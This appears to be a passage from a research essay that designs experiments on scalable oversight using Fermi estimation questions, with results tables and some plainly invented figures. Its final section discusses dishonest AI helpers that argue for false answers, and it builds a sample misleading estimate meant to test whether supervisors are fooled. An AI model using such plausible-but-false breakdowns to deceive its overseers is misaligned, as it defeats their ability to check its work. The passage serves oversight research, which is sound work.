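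One way to avoid easy questions is to use the sandwiching design of Bowman and colleagues, which selects tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided people and current models fail. Their experiment used exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about 5,000-word stories that participants had only five minutes to consult.

| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
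|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| People talking to the model | 75% | 77% |
| Specialists, or readers without a time limit | 90% | 94% |

(The 90% is an estimate of what a panel of specialists would score.)

The gap between the second and last rows leaves room to measure how much an oversight method helps. For Fermi questions, the equivalent is a gap in log error. A suitable question might be one that specialists usually answer to within a factor of two, while unaided workers and models typically miss by a factor of ten. The school question would probably be unsuitable because a plumber has little advantage over a parent. A question about the world's concrete is more promising because a language model confused concrete with cement in the Grand Canyon example, while an engineer who orders concrete knows that cement is only about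 a seventh of its weight.

Bowman and colleagues could replace the specialists with stored answers because each question had one right option. A stored answer to a Fermi question can be used to grade only the final estimate, so a Fermi version of the design needs specialists to say what a good breakdown looks like.

The questions also need to be chosen carefully. If an experimenter pilots 300 questions on a few people and keeps those with the worst estimates, some will be kept only because those people were unlucky. Estimates for these questions will improve in the main experiment whatever method people use. The experimenter should therefore compare methods on the same questions at the same time, and never compare a method's results with the pilot results.

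The 2022 experiment took two shortcuts that are worth avoiding. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they never had to decide for themselves when a method had become reliable. A Fermi experimenter could hold back the reference answers until the end. The researchers also excluded their two strongest participants after seeing the scores, which they acknowledge makes it harder to observe cases where help from the model fails. A Fermi experimenter could set the exclusion rule in advance.

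### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Even on well-chosen questions, people can get good results with a model without overseeing it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment. On the exam questions, participants who got the right answer had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who got it wrong (4.5 against 5.6), and participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the others.

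The message counts alone are weak evidence, because people may have asked more about harder questions. But a rough calculation also fits the suggestion. Suppose participants either knew an answer or guessed among the four options. To get 57% right on their own, they must have known about 43%. The model was right 57% of the time with a plain prompt, so if participants had accepted its answer to everything else, they would have got 76% right, close to the 75% they actually got. The calculation assumes that the questions people didn't know were no harder than average for the model, which is probably too optimistic.

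The same calculation gives 72% for the story questions, where people actually got 77%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between messages and accuracy on these questions. They argue that the strategy would have been of little use to people who hadn't had time to read the story.

Deferring to the model stops helping when the model knows everything the person knows. In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people two-option questions so hard that people answering unaided did little better than guessing. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could talk to it were right 69%.

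Workers could use the same strategy on a Fermi tree. Someone who checks a model's estimate for the school will correct the number of days in a week if it is wrong, but may accept 18 litres and 516 students because they have no better figures. Over many questions, this person will beat both the model and their own unaided estimates. An experimenter could test whether the person is also overseeing the model by looking only at leaves for which the person had no figure of their own, and checking whether they reject wrong values more often than right ones.

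### Six arms with the same total effort

The objection is about where a group's success comes from, so a test of it has to measure separately how much the tree, the leaves and the extra work contribute. Extra work is easy to overlook. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of language models working in teams, which included 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer from one model. The team's advantage disappeared in 53 of them when the team was compared instead with a pool of separate answers.

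One of the nine is a debate experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025), in which a vote taken before the debate was more accurate than the debate itself. Single answers were right 67.0% of the time, five copies of a model were right 71.5% of the time after debating, and a vote on the copies' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

Methods that produce the same number of answers can use different amounts of text. By a formula in the audit, five models that debate for two rounds produce ten answers but use as much text as 20 separate answers, if prompts and answers are equally long, because each model also has to read the other four models' answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi credits a team with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the resources being compared, and rules out a gain if the team fails to beat a baseline that used no more than the team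 did.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with multi-model systems limited to the same total amount of reasoning text. The questions require several facts in a chain. In one multi-model version, a planner split each question into roughly independent subtasks, separate workers answered them, and another model combined the results. With 500 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning in total, this version averaged 34% right, while a single model averaged 39%. With only 100 tokens, the divided version was slightly ahead, by 32% to 29%, but that was too little text for either to reason usefully.

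For an experiment with people, the budget could be ten minutes of work per question. Ought's Mosaic app already had a way to enforce this, since a worker who asked a sub-question could pass on part of their time with it. The total then stays at ten minutes however large the tree grows. The experiment would have six arms:

| Arm | Procedure | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One worker estimates the answer in any way they like | 10 minutes |
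| Pooled | Five workers each make a direct estimate, and the experimenter takes the geometric mean | 5 × 2 minutes |
| Solo tree | One worker writes a tree, answers its leaves and calculates the result | 10 minutes |
| Isolated tree | Isolated workers build a tree and answer its leaves | 10 minutes in turns of up to 2 |
| Expert tree | Isolated workers answer the leaves of a specialist's tree | up to 10 minutes in turns of up to 2 |
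| True leaves | The experimenter puts true values into the tree from the isolated-tree arm | none |

The main comparison is between the isolated tree and the pool. Both use short turns and the same total time, so the difference shows whether dividing the question works better than asking everyone the whole question. Comparing the direct worker with the pool shows whether one person thinking for ten minutes estimates better than five people thinking for two minutes each.

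Comparing the direct worker with the solo tree shows what one person gains by writing the steps down. This probably understates the value of a tree, because the direct worker may be multiplying in their head. Comparing the solo tree with the isolated tree shows how much accuracy is lost through isolation, although it may understate the loss because the isolated group can draw on several people's knowledge. The isolated tree can be less accurate than the solo tree and still be useful, because reasoning that a supervisor can read may be worth some loss of accuracy.

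The expert-tree arm tests the objection most directly. If anyone can see the right tree, isolated workers should do as well with their own trees as with an expert's. This arm breaks the rule against expert help in Bowman and colleagues' design, and the expert's time is outside the budget, so the arm is a diagnostic tool and not an oversight method. Its workers would also have more time per leaf, since they don't have to build a tree. The experimenter can remove that advantage by giving them only as much time per leaf as workers had in the isolated-tree arm.

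The last arm separates errors in the leaves from errors in the tree. MacGregor and Armstrong noted that one could insert known values where data are available, as they were for one part of their question about athletic shoes. Some leaves, like T5's "stations in Europe", will have no true value. The experimenter should count trees with such leaves as failures, because dropping them would make the workers' trees look better than they are.

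With 100 questions, the five arms that need workers would take about 83 hours of work, compared with about 50 hours for Ought's seven sessions. Nobody could work on the same question in two arms, so the experimenter would have to rotate people between arms from question to question.

### Two sets of invented results

The average absolute log errors below are invented. They illustrate results the six arms might produce on one set of questions with obvious trees and another with trees that are hard to find.

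| Arm | Obvious trees | Hard-to-find trees |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Solo tree | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Isolated tree | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| Expert tree | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| True leaves | 0.05 | 0.85 |

On the obvious trees, the isolated workers beat the pool by 0.25 in log error, which reduces the typical miss from a factor of 5.6 to a factor of 3.2. Isolation adds only 0.05 to the error. Using a specialist's tree reduces the error by only 0.02, as the sceptic would predict. These results show that the workers can divide the labour, but they provide hardly any evidence about whether the workers can find a good way to divide it.

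On the other set, the isolated workers do slightly worse than the pool. Correct facts would reduce their error only from 1.05 to 0.85, while a specialist's tree would reduce it to 0.55, so their main problem is the tree. A solo worker with the same total time has an error of 0.70, perhaps because someone who can see the whole problem notices when a tree is going wrong. An experimenter who tested only obvious trees would report a success and miss these weaknesses.

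The experimenter also needs the signed errors on each question, because averages of absolute errors can't show how tree and leaf errors interact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the isolated workers' estimate for a school has a log error of +0.10, and that their tree with true leaf values has a log error of −0.60. The leaves then contributed +0.70. The workers might have counted only drinking water, which is a quarter of the total, and overestimated how much students drink by a factor of five. Their estimate is only 26% too high, but correcting the leaf values would lower it to a quarter of the true value.

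### What easy questions are good for

Ought first aimed to reach a stage where groups could reliably solve simple problems in pieces. Much of what it learned was practical. For instance, it had expected human managers to assign the work during a session, but this was harder than it looked, so it wrote an automatic scheduler instead. Easy Fermi questions can reveal such faults with little effort. If a group fails on the question about the school's water, the experimenter can look for a problem in the software or the instructions without wondering whether the subject was too difficult.

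Experimenters can also use easy trees to study how errors accumulate, by measuring how strongly the errors in different leaves are correlated. This would require no extra data, because the arm with true leaves already needs the true value of every leaf.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain judgments whose errors are related. In its example, ten research papers each suggest that a new AI system is safe, but all depend on the same assumption. Someone who treats them as independent will be far too confident. Fermi trees offer a simpler version of this problem with a known answer. It is simpler because we already know to multiply the leaves, whereas there is no known formula for combining ten papers.

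A failure on an easy question can be informative even if a success isn't. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a method that would work on hard tasks passes an easy test 95% of the time, and one that wouldn't still passes 80% of the time. Someone who starts with even odds should put the chance that the method works on hard tasks at 54% after a pass and 20% after a failure. A failure on a very hard question would be less informative, because a sound method might also fail when it has only a few workers.

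Also, not everyone can see how to break down a Fermi question. Kalyan and colleagues point out that Fermi questions, unlike some earlier question sets, don't spell out their own breakdown. The facts and sub-questions in realFP contain about four nouns on average that the question doesn't mention. This is weak evidence of difficulty, because a new noun can be easy to think of, like "student" in the school question. The calculator test in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* is better evidence, because small models did worse when they had to list factors than with their ordinary prompt. Even researchers can choose a bad breakdown, as MacGregor and Armstrong did for Argentine immigrants.

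Experimenters can therefore select harder questions, but they should check why the questions are hard. Everyone may badly estimate the number of rivets in a particular bridge because nobody knows the leaf values, and selecting such questions would make the experiment a test of factual knowledge. If estimates stay bad when the leaf values are correct but improve with a specialist's tree, the difficulty is in the breakdown. A pilot testing both conditions could find suitable questions, as long as the main experiment used new people.

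### Context, contested judgment and dishonest help

Even with harder trees, the workers would have very little to read. A Fermi question is usually one sentence long, and its leaves are shorter still. Much of the work that people want to supervise comes with a long document or a large body of code, and the meaning of one part may depend on another. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives an extreme example, which asks whether three coin flips produced an odd number of heads. The answer is obvious to anyone who sees all three flips, but someone who sees only one or two knows nothing about it. Workers can still solve this by reporting every flip, but a worker who reports only what seems relevant may omit something the answer depends on.

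Dividing the work might also help most on long or cluttered texts. Tran and Kiela show mathematically that messages about a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text itself, so an ideal reader of the whole text never does worse than a team that relies on messages. But real models lose track of long or cluttered texts, so a team that splits up the reading may do better. Fermi questions are too short to show either a loss or a benefit from dividing the work.

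Fermi questions also avoid contested judgment. The answer to a leaf question may be unknown, but specialists usually agree on what would count as the right number. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a different kind of sub-question: how relevant is an experiment on a deliberately flawed model to whether the next model will scheme? Experts may disagree even after reading everything. Splitting the main task can still help if each such judgment is easier to get right than the whole, but that is an open question. The paper suggests testing methods on tasks that a specialist can check and a non-specialist can't, or on finished research that a model hasn't seen. Such tasks could include disagreements over what the evidence means, which almost no Fermi question does.

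Finally, nobody in the six arms is trying to mislead anyone. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 people a model's answers to questions about law, surgery and an invented language, then gave them about 20 minutes per question to check the answer online. The model wasn't trying to deceive them, but after this research they were on average more confident in its answer even when it was wrong. Many had found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as support.

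Accuracy alone is a bad measure of protection against deception. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out that a judge who believes everything will score well as long as the model is usually honest. They instead compare how strongly a judge believes a helper who argues for the true answer with how strongly the judge believes one who argues for a false answer. If the judge gives the honest helper's answer a probability of 0.8 and the dishonest helper's answer 0.6, the score is the difference between their natural logarithms, about 0.29. A judge who believes both equally scores zero, however accurate the judge is when the helper is honest. In their small test on school mathematics, with a language model as judge, conversation with a single helper did worse on this measure than leaving the judge without help.

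The same comparison would work for a Fermi tree. One group of supervisors could see the honest estimate for the school, with 18 litres per student and 516 students. Another group could see 57 litres and 1,632 students, which brings the total to about 650,000 litres a week. Each figure is believable for some school, but the answer is ten times too high.
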